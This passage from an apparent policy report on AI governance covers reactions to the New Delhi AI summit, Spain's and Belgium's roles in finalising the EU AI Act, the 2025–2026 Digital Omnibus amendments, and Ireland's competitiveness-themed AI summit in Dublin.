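They also worry about the environmental impact of data centres. They cite estimates that data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025, and most of India's are in cities already short of water. Companies can build data centres without a full environmental impact assessment because the relevant rules do not explicitly cover them. India had signed the summit's principles on efficient AI, but these are also voluntary.

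### Complaints about access and influence

Civil society groups had more opportunity to take part in New Delhi than at Bletchley Park. India accredited their events, put some of their sessions on the main programme and opened the summit to the public. But in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), who ran a side event with more than 400 participants, report little connection between such discussions and what governments decided. Civil society groups could speak on panels but had no part in setting the agenda, and they were not allowed in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

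They also complained that the declaration did not address human rights and that nobody was responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept their promises. DFRLab added that workers' organisations were barely represented, although jobs and skills were among the summit's main subjects.

People concerned with frontier risks were disappointed for a different reason. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed dangers such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments. DFRLab partly defended the host, pointing out that earlier summits had not produced binding standards either. But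 the earlier hosts, France included, had at least got governments to name some of the risks.

India's ministers mostly answered by pointing to the support they had won. Vaishnaw told reporters that the idea of spreading AI resources to everyone in society "has been accepted by all", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In July, at the UN dialogue in Geneva, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh listed human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as principles "reflected in the recent India AI Impact Summit" (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)), but none of the three appears in the declaration. He argued more convincingly that developing countries could not take a meaningful part in governing AI until they had closed the gaps in their own capacity.

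Separately from the declaration, fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. The network is meant to support safety research suited to developing countries.

### What has happened since

The clearest follow-up to the company promises so far is a July 2026 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, which cites the promises and recommends how to test for the most serious risks in more languages. The paper reports no results from individual companies. The signatories have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish their usage data.

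India's partnership with the United States has moved faster. In November 2026 the two countries and other partners agreed the San Francisco Declaration, which covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks for AI (Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). The investment boom has also revived the question of dependence, which India had made central to its summit. In October the Hindi newspaper Patrika asked whether India would own the technology or merely become a "digital back-office" that houses servers for foreign companies (Patrika's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)).

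## Spain and Belgium, 2023–2024: completing the EU AI Act

While the hosts of the first summits were collecting signatures on non-binding texts, Spain and Belgium chaired the last stage of talks on a law, the EU AI Act. Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and reached a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 8 December. Belgium took over in January 2024 and won the approval of all 27 member states, despite French resistance. The two presidencies strongly influenced the timetable but had less influence on the content. The binding rules for general-purpose models came mainly from Parliament, and the exceptions that let police use facial recognition came from national governments. Spain's clearest contribution to the text was a system of tiers, with stricter rules for the most capable models.

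### What Spain inherited

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, adapting much of its method from EU product safety law, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The rules for an AI system would depend on its intended use. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. Providers of "high-risk" systems, for example software that selects job candidates, would have to manage the risks and show that they met the rules before selling the system. Most other systems would face light rules or none. The proposal had no specific rules for models that can serve many purposes.

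Spain was the sixth country to chair the Council's work on the proposal. Under the fourth, the Czech Republic, ministers adopted a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They had settled little about general-purpose AI. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some high-risk requirements would apply to it, but the Commission would work out how in a follow-up rule called an implementing act. Ministers also wanted to let police use real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places for certain purposes.

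Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after six months of public excitement about ChatGPT. Members (MEPs) wanted binding duties for all developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) notes that no other draft had detailed rules for such models. MEPs also wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public places outright, and to require an assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before anyone used it.

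Trilogues began in mid-June. When Spain took the chair two weeks later, both sides had already fixed their opening positions.

### The order in which Spain took the issues

Spain told the other governments in May 2023 that AI would be its top priority, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Spain had a general election on 23 July, and the law firm Linklaters doubted in its commentary *Spanish EU Presidency and the AI Act* whether Spain could complete the Act by the end of the year.

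Spain's presidency began with three fairly narrow questions: the definition of AI, the fundamental rights assessment, and how to decide which systems were high-risk. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* describes the options Spain prepared for a working party on 5 July. On each question, governments could keep the Council's position or move towards Parliament's, and some questions also had an option in between. Five days later Spain asked governments in writing where they could be flexible, so it would know its limits before the trilogue on 18 July. The Council eventually accepted the fundamental rights assessment and Parliament's preference for a definition in line with the OECD's.

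Starting there let Spain show Parliament some early progress. It also left foundation models and policing, the two subjects most likely to prevent the law from passing, for the last ten weeks of the year.

On 17 October Spain circulated a paper of possible compromises, or "landing zones", according to *AI Act* (2023), a report by the Brussels news site Euractiv. The paper divided general-purpose AI into three tiers. All foundation models would meet transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would have additional duties, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement co-signed by the German developer Aleph Alpha. The third tier covered general-purpose systems built on such models. The negotiators made progress on the subject at a trilogue on 24 October and scheduled what they hoped would be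 the last trilogue for 6 December.

Spain then turned the idea into draft law. On 7 November, five days after the Bletchley Park summit ended, it proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce some of the duties on foundation models, along with the power to demand access to a model. Another law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), adds that "high-impact" models would undergo adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, Spain also wanted to abolish the exemption for open-source models.

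### The paper by France, Germany and Italy

The plan nearly collapsed on 10 November. France and Germany said at a technical meeting that they wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10 per cent at most (*After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

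Eight days later the two governments and Italy set out their alternative in an informal position paper, or "non-paper", titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, because the risks lay in the uses. Model developers would follow codes of conduct under what the three governments called "mandatory self-regulation". Authorities would impose no penalties at first and could later do so only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

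Their argument was reasonable, since the Commission had built the Act around uses, and the same model can end up in a harmless product or a dangerous one. But a firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and usually cannot fix its faults. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to put all the burdens on such firms, since model developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. It proposed two tiers "in line with Spain", with disclosure requirements for every model and further duties for high-impact ones.

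The three governments also had industries to protect. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that hoped to compete with American developers. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, said that a Mistral co-founder and former state secretary had direct access to President Emmanuel Macron and had shaped the French position. Bertuzzi thought national governments were the biggest lobbyists in Brussels, while lobbying against a measure by large American companies tended to unite politicians against the companies.

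The Council's voting rules made the paper a serious threat. To block a law, opponents need at least four countries that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half, so they needed only one more country, of any size.

Spain negotiated directly with the three governments and split its request for a new mandate in two. It took police use of AI to the national ambassadors on 24 November and left foundation models, enforcement and penalties for 1 December, according to IAPP's *European Council presidency circulates AI Act compromise text for law enforcement* (2023). Meanwhile, the Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

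On 27 November, between the two ambassadors' meetings, Spain told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that MEPs would accept a code only alongside legal duties. They wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. The ambassadors approved the revised mandate on 1 December. Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who led the talks, called it a "sufficiently concrete but also broad mandate" (Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023)). French and German ministers were still warning against haste that week.

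### The deal of December 2023

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators talked for 22 hours, until Thursday lunchtime, then resumed on Friday morning and finished shortly before midnight. They agreed on rules for foundation models in the first session and spent Friday on banned uses and national security.

| Issue | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
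|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Commission to set the rules later | Binding duties for all foundation models | Transparency duties for all, stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Real-time biometric identification by police in public | Allowed for certain purposes | Banned | Allowed for certain purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Users must tell people about it | Banned at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Banned at work and in education |
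| Fundamental rights assessment | Not required | Required | Required |
| Definition of AI | Council's own | In line with the OECD's | In line with the OECD's |

All developers of general-purpose models would have to comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material, and most would also have to keep technical documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, keep them secure and report their energy efficiency. A model would fall into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, but developers and regulators can estimate it before testing the model.

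France, Germany and Italy gave up their main demand, that codes replace binding rules, but they got codes that would help companies comply with the rules. Agence Europe attributed these codes to the three governments, while a European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed them among the things MEPs had insisted on. Parliament gave up its demand for the full set of duties on every foundation model. Developers of open-source models would not need to keep the technical documentation unless the model posed a systemic risk, but the duties on copyright and the training summary would still apply.

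Parliament lost more on biometric surveillance. Police could use real-time identification in public places to find victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific terrorist threat, or to locate people suspected of certain serious crimes listed in the Act. In return, MEPs obtained limits on time and place and a requirement for prior judicial authorisation. They also won bans on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, and on using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or political opinion. The predictive-policing ban covered only predictions about individuals based on their personal traits, so police could still analyse aggregate crime data.

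Governments obtained several more exceptions. The Act would not apply to military systems, including those that contractors operate. Police could use a high-risk system in an emergency before it had passed its conformity assessment. They would also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

Each side therefore did best on the subject where it was more united. Parliament was united on foundation models, while the Council was divided. Governments had resisted restrictions on police use of AI throughout the talks. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had told IAPP in November that the main disputes were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. The outcome looks as if the two sides traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other, but they negotiated in private and no published record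 shows an explicit trade.

### Belgium refuses to reopen the text

The deal was still incomplete when Spain's term ended. Bertuzzi said the day after the talks that some articles did not yet have an agreed text. Officials spent the next weeks on the details, and several governments tried to use this work to change the substance. By then the negotiators had settled the operative articles, so governments' influence was mostly limited to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law.

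Belgium presented the final version on 24 January 2024 and scheduled the ambassadors' vote for 2 February. Most governments still had reservations because they had not had time to study the text. Bertuzzi (2024) described Belgium's approach as "take-it-or-leave-it". Belgium resisted significant changes, which might have cost it the agreement with Parliament, and kept to the date although France tried to delay the vote. The short timetable left lawyers time to polish the text and limited last-minute lobbying.

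France wanted new talks with Parliament as well as a delay. The office of its economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, asked for the talks, and Belgium answered that there was no time (PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy*). Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions*, reported that Germany also wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI, and that some governments hoped to reduce the powers of the AI Office, the new Commission department that would supervise the models.

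France was relying on Germany, which changed sides on 30 January. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, a liberal, had become isolated within the governing coalition and dropped his objections. France and Italy together had less than 30 per cent of the EU's population, so they needed another fairly large country to block the law. Italy then decided not to oppose the text. According to Bertuzzi, it had no leading AI start-up to defend and wanted to avoid a quarrel while it chaired the G7, where AI was a major subject. The French government was also divided. Its culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders, and its interior ministry was happy with the police exceptions.

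All 27 ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February. France said it had obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a mention of trade secrets in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The French economy ministry said "we have been heard". Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), a note from a digital rights think tank, said France had backed down on both copyright transparency and the threshold. Open Future's account was more accurate, since the definition of systemic risk had not changed. France had gained some influence over how the Commission would apply the law but had changed very little of the law itself. Austria and Slovakia voted in favour but recorded their concerns in separate statements.

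Parliament approved the Act in March by 523 votes to 46. Ministers gave their final approval on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened. Baccini (2024) set out the timetable in *The world's first artificial intelligence legislation will be fully in place*. The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after one year, most other rules after two years, and the rules for some high-risk systems after three years.

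### How much the presidencies changed

The release of ChatGPT made general-purpose models a political issue, and Parliament wrote the first detailed rules for them before Spain's presidency began, so neither Spain nor Belgium put them on the agenda. Bertuzzi remembered people asking in 2021 why the EU was regulating a technology that had not yet arrived, but by December 2023 they were complaining that the EU was too slow.

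The deadline also came from outside, and any presidency would have faced it. Tudorache regarded 6 December as the last date for a deal that could pass before the European Parliament elections in June 2024. His fellow negotiator Brando Benifei wanted the EU "to put our chip on the table" because the United States had issued an executive order on AI, the G7 had agreed a code of conduct and the UK had held its summit. This is some evidence that the Bletchley Park summit encouraged European lawmakers to finish, but not that it changed what they wrote. Parliament had adopted its rules on foundation models almost five months before the summit.

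Spain's influence is easier to see in the drafting. The final law includes the division between ordinary and very capable models from Spain's October paper, as well as adversarial testing and central enforcement by the Commission from its November proposal. It does not include the third tier or Spain's plan to abolish the open-source exemption. Spain cannot take sole credit for what remained, because the Commission's compromise text also kept the tiers. Still, a tiered law was not the obvious outcome in the summer of 2023, when the Council had no rules of its own for foundation models and Parliament wanted one set of rules for all of them.

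Spain's handling of the French-led revolt is harder to judge. On 27 November it was insisting on codes of conduct, and by 7 December it had accepted binding rules. It may have defended the three governments' position until it yielded because Parliament would not sign anything weaker. Or it may have preferred binding rules all along, as its own November draft suggests, and used its broad mandate to get them. Both accounts fit the public record. In either case, the three governments then faced a completed agreement, which was much harder to oppose than a draft. This is the advantage in trilogues that Vaznonytė describes.

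The large states had less influence than their size suggests. Together they could have blocked the Act, but they disliked only part of it and none wanted to be responsible for its failure. The revolt ended mainly because Germany reversed its position, and it did so because of coalition politics in Berlin, not because of anything Belgium did. Belgium helped by giving France little time to find other allies and no amended text to rally them around.

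Belgium's wider record gives some idea of what a determined presidency can do. *Brokering Deals in EU Trilogues* (Laloux, Delreux and Mercenier, 2026) examined 158 proposals that were pending in January 2024. Belgium had named 84 of them as priorities and reached a deal on 56 per cent of those, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. When the researchers controlled for six other features of each proposal, such as its complexity and age, the odds of a deal were still 6.7 times as high for a priority. This does not prove that Belgium's effort made the difference because, as the researchers concede, Belgium may have prioritised files it knew were close to agreement.

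Laloux and colleagues' data exclude the AI Act, because Spain had already made the deal. But they found that Belgium was less likely to reach a deal on a priority file when MEPs had held more meetings about it with companies and campaign groups. They think outside attention makes governments bargain harder. Few EU laws attracted as much attention as the AI Act, which suggests that Spain's task was difficult.

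The strongest argument that the presidencies mattered is that a hostile one could have stalled the Act. France had held the presidency in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT. If its turn had come in late 2023, it could have scheduled fewer meetings, offered Parliament nothing beyond codes of conduct and let the negotiations run past the elections. A new Parliament and a new Commission would then have had to decide whether to continue. With so little time left, Spain's and Belgium's desire to finish the Act probably mattered more than their drafting.

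To finish on time, the negotiators often left details of the Act to be settled later. Benifei had suggested this in November 2023, proposing that the AI Office develop some of them. Bertuzzi counted around 20 pieces of secondary legislation that the Commission would still have to issue. PubAffairs Bruxelles later credited the Spanish presidency with an achievement but criticised the Act for putting off clarity on definitions and rules, sometimes deliberately. Companies and national authorities therefore had to prepare for duties whose details were still missing, which became one of the main arguments for amending the law from 2025.

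## Denmark, Cyprus and Ireland, 2025–2026: amending the AI Act

The EU started amending the AI Act before most of its rules applied. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Denmark chaired the first discussions. Cyprus negotiated the text and secured its adoption on 29 June 2026, and the new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July and inherited a separate proposal, the wider Digital Omnibus, which would change data protection and privacy law. By early December Ireland had brought the governments to a common position but had not reached a deal with Parliament.

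### Why the Commission reopened the Act

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. But the standards fell behind schedule, and governments were slow to set up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, cites both delays in its preamble as reasons for amending the Act. The standards are voluntary, so companies could have complied without them, but at a higher cost and with less certainty that regulators would agree.

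There was also a political reason. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report on European competitiveness that heavy regulation was helping to hold back the EU's technology companies. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished, describes what followed. In October 2024 the heads of government called on the EU institutions to act on Draghi's report and on another by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. On 8 November, meeting in Budapest during Hungary's presidency, they called for a "simplification revolution" to drastically cut paperwork, especially for smaller firms. From February 2025 the Commission responded with ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

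Denmark wanted to go further than the Commission. Before the proposal appeared, telecommunications ministers met in Luxembourg, where Germany was open to postponing parts of the AI Act. Danish digital minister Caroline Stage Olsen called for a moratorium on all new digital rules, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, avoided a commitment and warned that even discussing a delay would make companies less willing to apply the rules. When Denmark took over the presidency in July 2025, Stage Olsen told Euronews (2025) that there were "no sacred cows" among the EU's digital laws.

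### Two proposals in one package

The Commission published two proposals on the same day, and press reports often call both of them the Digital Omnibus.

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly amends the AI Act. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months and starting them once it had confirmed that the standards were ready (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). It also proposed extending some exemptions for small firms to slightly larger ones, letting more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and giving its AI Office more power.

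The wider Digital Omnibus amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and EU rules on cookies, data access and cyberattack reporting. It affects AI mainly through the GDPR, which limits how developers can use personal data to train models. The Commission promoted the whole package as saving businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

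### Denmark's six weeks

Denmark had only six weeks with the package before its term ended. On 21 November, the Commission presented it to the Antici Group on Simplification, a committee of national officials that handles omnibus packages on every subject. The Commission's slides described simplification as "a support tool to EU competitiveness" (Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025)). The original AI Act had gone through the telecommunications working party. The change of committee probably encouraged governments to discuss the Act more as a matter of cost and paperwork than as technology policy.

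The group met again on 1 and 15 December, and fourteen governments, including Ireland's, sent written comments. On 5 December telecommunications ministers discussed the package for the first time. They welcomed it as a way to cut costs but said that simplification "should not lead to deregulation" or weaken essential protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 5 December 2025* (2025). Denmark collected these reactions and left the drafting to Cyprus.

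On 18 December, before its term began, Cyprus sent governments a note on the AI proposal to discuss at a meeting on 9 January.

### Cyprus and the race to August

Cyprus hoped to have a negotiating mandate by March or April, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council launches technical work on simplifying AI Act*. It circulated its first compromise text on 23 January, a second on 13 February and a third in time for a meeting on 9 March.

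These drafts moved away from the Commission's proposal, mostly towards stricter rules. One dispute was about "AI literacy", the duty on companies to ensure their staff understand the AI systems they work with. Belgium, France, Malta and Spain insisted that this duty stay mainly with companies, though they accepted that the EU could help (Stieffatre, in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*). The second text limited the AI Office's new powers, which some governments saw as an intrusion on their own authorities.

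The ambassadors adopted the Council's position on 13 March. It replaced the Commission's conditional delay with fixed dates and added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Council's press release, reposted by the transatlantic business group EACCNY, said governments had "broadly maintained the thrust" of the proposal, while Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that the text restrained the Commission's ambitions. Both descriptions were partly right, because governments accepted the delay, which mattered most to companies, but resisted many of the smaller changes.

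Parliament voted on its amendments on 26 March. The two sides expected to finish in late April but failed to agree on how the Act should apply to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. Under the agreement, the Act would no longer apply directly to machinery, but for other products it only let the Commission lift requirements that duplicate existing safety law. The Commission had not proposed amending the machinery law, so that change came from the negotiations.

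Formal approval took another seven weeks. The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, Parliament on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, with one day of Cyprus's term left. As late as 12 June, Carolan (2026), in *Ireland Targets AI Omnibus, Child Safety in EU Presidency Agenda*, had expected the final steps to fall to Ireland. Only the signing on 8 July and publication on 24 July took place during the Irish presidency. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force three days after publication because it included an urgency clause.

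### What the law delayed

The table compares the dates in the original Act with those in the amended one.

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
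| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The 16-month delay to the high-risk rules gives companies more time to launch systems that may never have to comply. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The amended law makes clear that one unit is enough, so a company that lawfully sells a single copy of a recruitment system before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same system afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

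The amendments did not delay or weaken the duties on general-purpose models, including the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties overlap most with what governments and companies discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The delay was therefore much less of a setback for frontier AI safety than for people affected by high-risk systems.

### What it added and weakened

The main addition is the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if the system can foreseeably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by producing the material on purpose. The second condition could affect general image generators as well as specialised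 "nudification" apps, because a provider cannot avoid the ban just by stating another purpose.

The AI Office also gained power, despite the governments' resistance. It alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies, fine them and impose daily penalties until they comply. National authorities kept control of several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and financial institutions. If a national authority suspects that a company the Office supervises has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. This puts the products of most frontier developers under one regulator, although the law provides only for "adequate resources" to do the job.

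Other changes reduced what companies have to do:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must "take measures to support" it, without guaranteeing any particular level.
- AI used in a product solely for convenience or better performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. Fewer products will therefore be high-risk.
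- The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where requirements for other products can lapse because existing safety law protects people at least as well.
- Small and medium-sized firms, and some slightly larger ones, can use simpler documentation.

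### Ireland and the wider Digital Omnibus

Cyprus also worked on the wider proposal and had written four compromise texts by June. Governments mostly agreed on the GDPR but remained divided over trade secrets, cookies and the reporting of cyberattacks, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Council had planned to settle its position at the end of June, but the item came off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Denmark was one of the seven, although it had pressed for GDPR reform a year earlier. More than 30 business associations had campaigned for the postponement, which one of them, a Czech trade body, called a "limited but tangible success" (AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026)).

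Ireland needed almost four months to reach an agreement, on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, sets out the main points:

- **Personal data.** Governments kept the GDPR's current definition. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, so that data that could identify someone would not always count as personal. Governments had opposed this since February.
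- **AI training.** Developers could use sensitive personal data to train models, subject to new safeguards, and the text clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data in training.
- **Cookies.** Websites would not need consent for some purposes, such as measuring their audience or keeping a device secure.
- **Cyberattacks.** Companies would report incidents through national portals, instead of the single EU portal that the Commission had proposed.

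Talks could not begin until Parliament had settled its own position, and there was no agreement by early December. With less than a month left in its presidency, Ireland will almost certainly pass the trilogues to Lithuania. Carolan had predicted in June that Ireland would make progress on the package but was unlikely to conclude it by the end of the year.

### Simplification or deregulation

Critics saw the AI deal as Europe "caving in to Big Tech", according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). They objected even more strongly to the wider package. The Austrian privacy group noyb obtained a leaked paper and said it showed the Irish presidency proposing to put AI companies' pursuit of profit above Europeans' fundamental rights, a plan noyb called "digital expropriation" (noyb's *KI*). Ireland was especially open to this criticism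 because Google, Meta and several other American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Rudl (2026) wrote in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's October position would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

The Commission and all three presidencies rejected the charge. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" or lower standards (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the October text would reduce burdens while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Some businesses had the opposite complaint. The Swedish employers'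 confederation thought the Council's retreat from reforming the GDPR was a step in entirely the wrong direction (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

The AI law does simplify some procedures. For example, a laboratory that certifies products under several safety laws can now apply once for approval, and an organisation assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights can reuse parts of its data protection assessment. Neither change takes protection away from anyone, but the delay does. Someone whom a recruitment system wrongly rejects in 2027 will lack safeguards that the original Act would have provided, and the exemption for existing systems could extend that gap for years. So the claim that standards have not fallen is mostly true of what the high-risk rules require, but not of when they apply or which systems they cover.

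Industry's influence on the package is harder to judge. The preamble to the AI law cites consultations with "stakeholders" as a reason to relax the literacy duty, and the business campaign in June sought what eight governments also wanted. But companies did not get the narrower definition of personal data, and the AI law subjected them to a stronger regulator and a new ban. The heads of government had also made simplification EU policy a year before the proposal. Industry pressure probably helped create that policy, but it did not determine the details.

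### What the handovers and the deadline changed

The change from Denmark to Cyprus made little difference to the AI proposal, because the same committee continued the work and Cyprus had its first note ready before Denmark left the chair. Denmark was keener on deregulation than most governments, but the drafts that followed its term became stricter because other governments asked for that. If Denmark had held the chair until March, it might have steered the text somewhat closer to the Commission's version, but it would have faced the same objections. The change from Cyprus to Ireland delayed the wider package more, because Ireland had to take over an unfinished compromise just before the summer break, but governments kept the same position on the definition of personal data under both presidencies.

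The August 2026 deadline had more influence. Without a deal, the high-risk rules would have taken effect automatically, before the standards were finished and, in some countries, before there was an authority to enforce them. Few governments wanted that, which explains why Cyprus put the AI proposal first and why negotiators reached a deal within about two weeks of the failure in April. The wider proposal came from the same package and went through the same committee under the same presidencies. The AI law took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the wider proposal had not reached trilogues after eleven. The comparison is imperfect because the wider proposal changes more laws and the GDPR is politically sensitive, but the lack of a deadline also made it easy for eight governments to ask for more time in June.

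Because of the deadline, lawmakers also had to amend the high-risk rules before anyone had applied them. They had evidence that companies and governments were unprepared, but none about whether the rules worked. Fixed dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's conditional delay would have, but the same problem could recur. Under the law, the Commission is to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but there is no provision for what happens if they are late again. Lithuania and Greece will hold the presidency in the months before the new deadline of December 2027.

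## Dublin, autumn 2026: an AI summit hosted by an EU presidency

While Ireland was chairing the talks on the wider Digital Omnibus, Dublin hosted two meetings about AI, neither of which was part of the AI summit series. On 14 October the Irish government held the International AI Summit, a one-day conference on European competitiveness where most speakers came from business. There it launched the Dublin Declaration, a non-binding text on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI that Italy and Spain did not sign. On 13 November the EU's heads of state or government met in the city for their first discussion devoted to AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, called that meeting, and he, not Ireland, was responsible for its agenda. Participants discussed the dangers of AI at both meetings, but neither imposed a new legal duty on the companies that develop frontier models.

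### A summit about competitiveness

Ireland announced the theme of its summit soon after Niamh Smyth, its junior minister for AI, attended the New Delhi summit. She called the Dublin event an opportunity "to shape the European agenda on AI at the highest level". In March the theme was "Enabling AI to Power European Growth", according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland's International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*. The organisers had changed the wording by 13 April, when they published the department's *Harnessing AI* (2026). In June the department's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* gave the theme as "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness".

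The change was small, since both versions were about the economy, but the new wording matched the EU's vocabulary. Competitiveness was the subject of Mario Draghi's 2024 report and a main reason for the omnibus packages. Ireland's enterprise minister, Peter Burke, described it in June as an important theme of the presidency. Neither version mentioned safety, although Burke had said in March that the summit would highlight Ireland's commitment to "responsible AI, safety and skills development".

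The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's event page, *International AI Summit*, lists three subjects: the use of AI in particular sectors, Europe's computing infrastructure, and "the AI opportunity ahead". The department's summit website, also titled *International AI Summit*, adds themes that ran through all three, including "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage". Ireland kept safety on the programme, but mainly as something that would help European companies sell AI, which is what Jonas Tallberg calls agenda-structuring.

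The expected audience also changed. In March the department expected more than a thousand people, including heads of government and academics. By June it projected 1,500 delegates and listed chief executives, investors, multinationals, public sector leaders and the media. Attendance was by invitation only.

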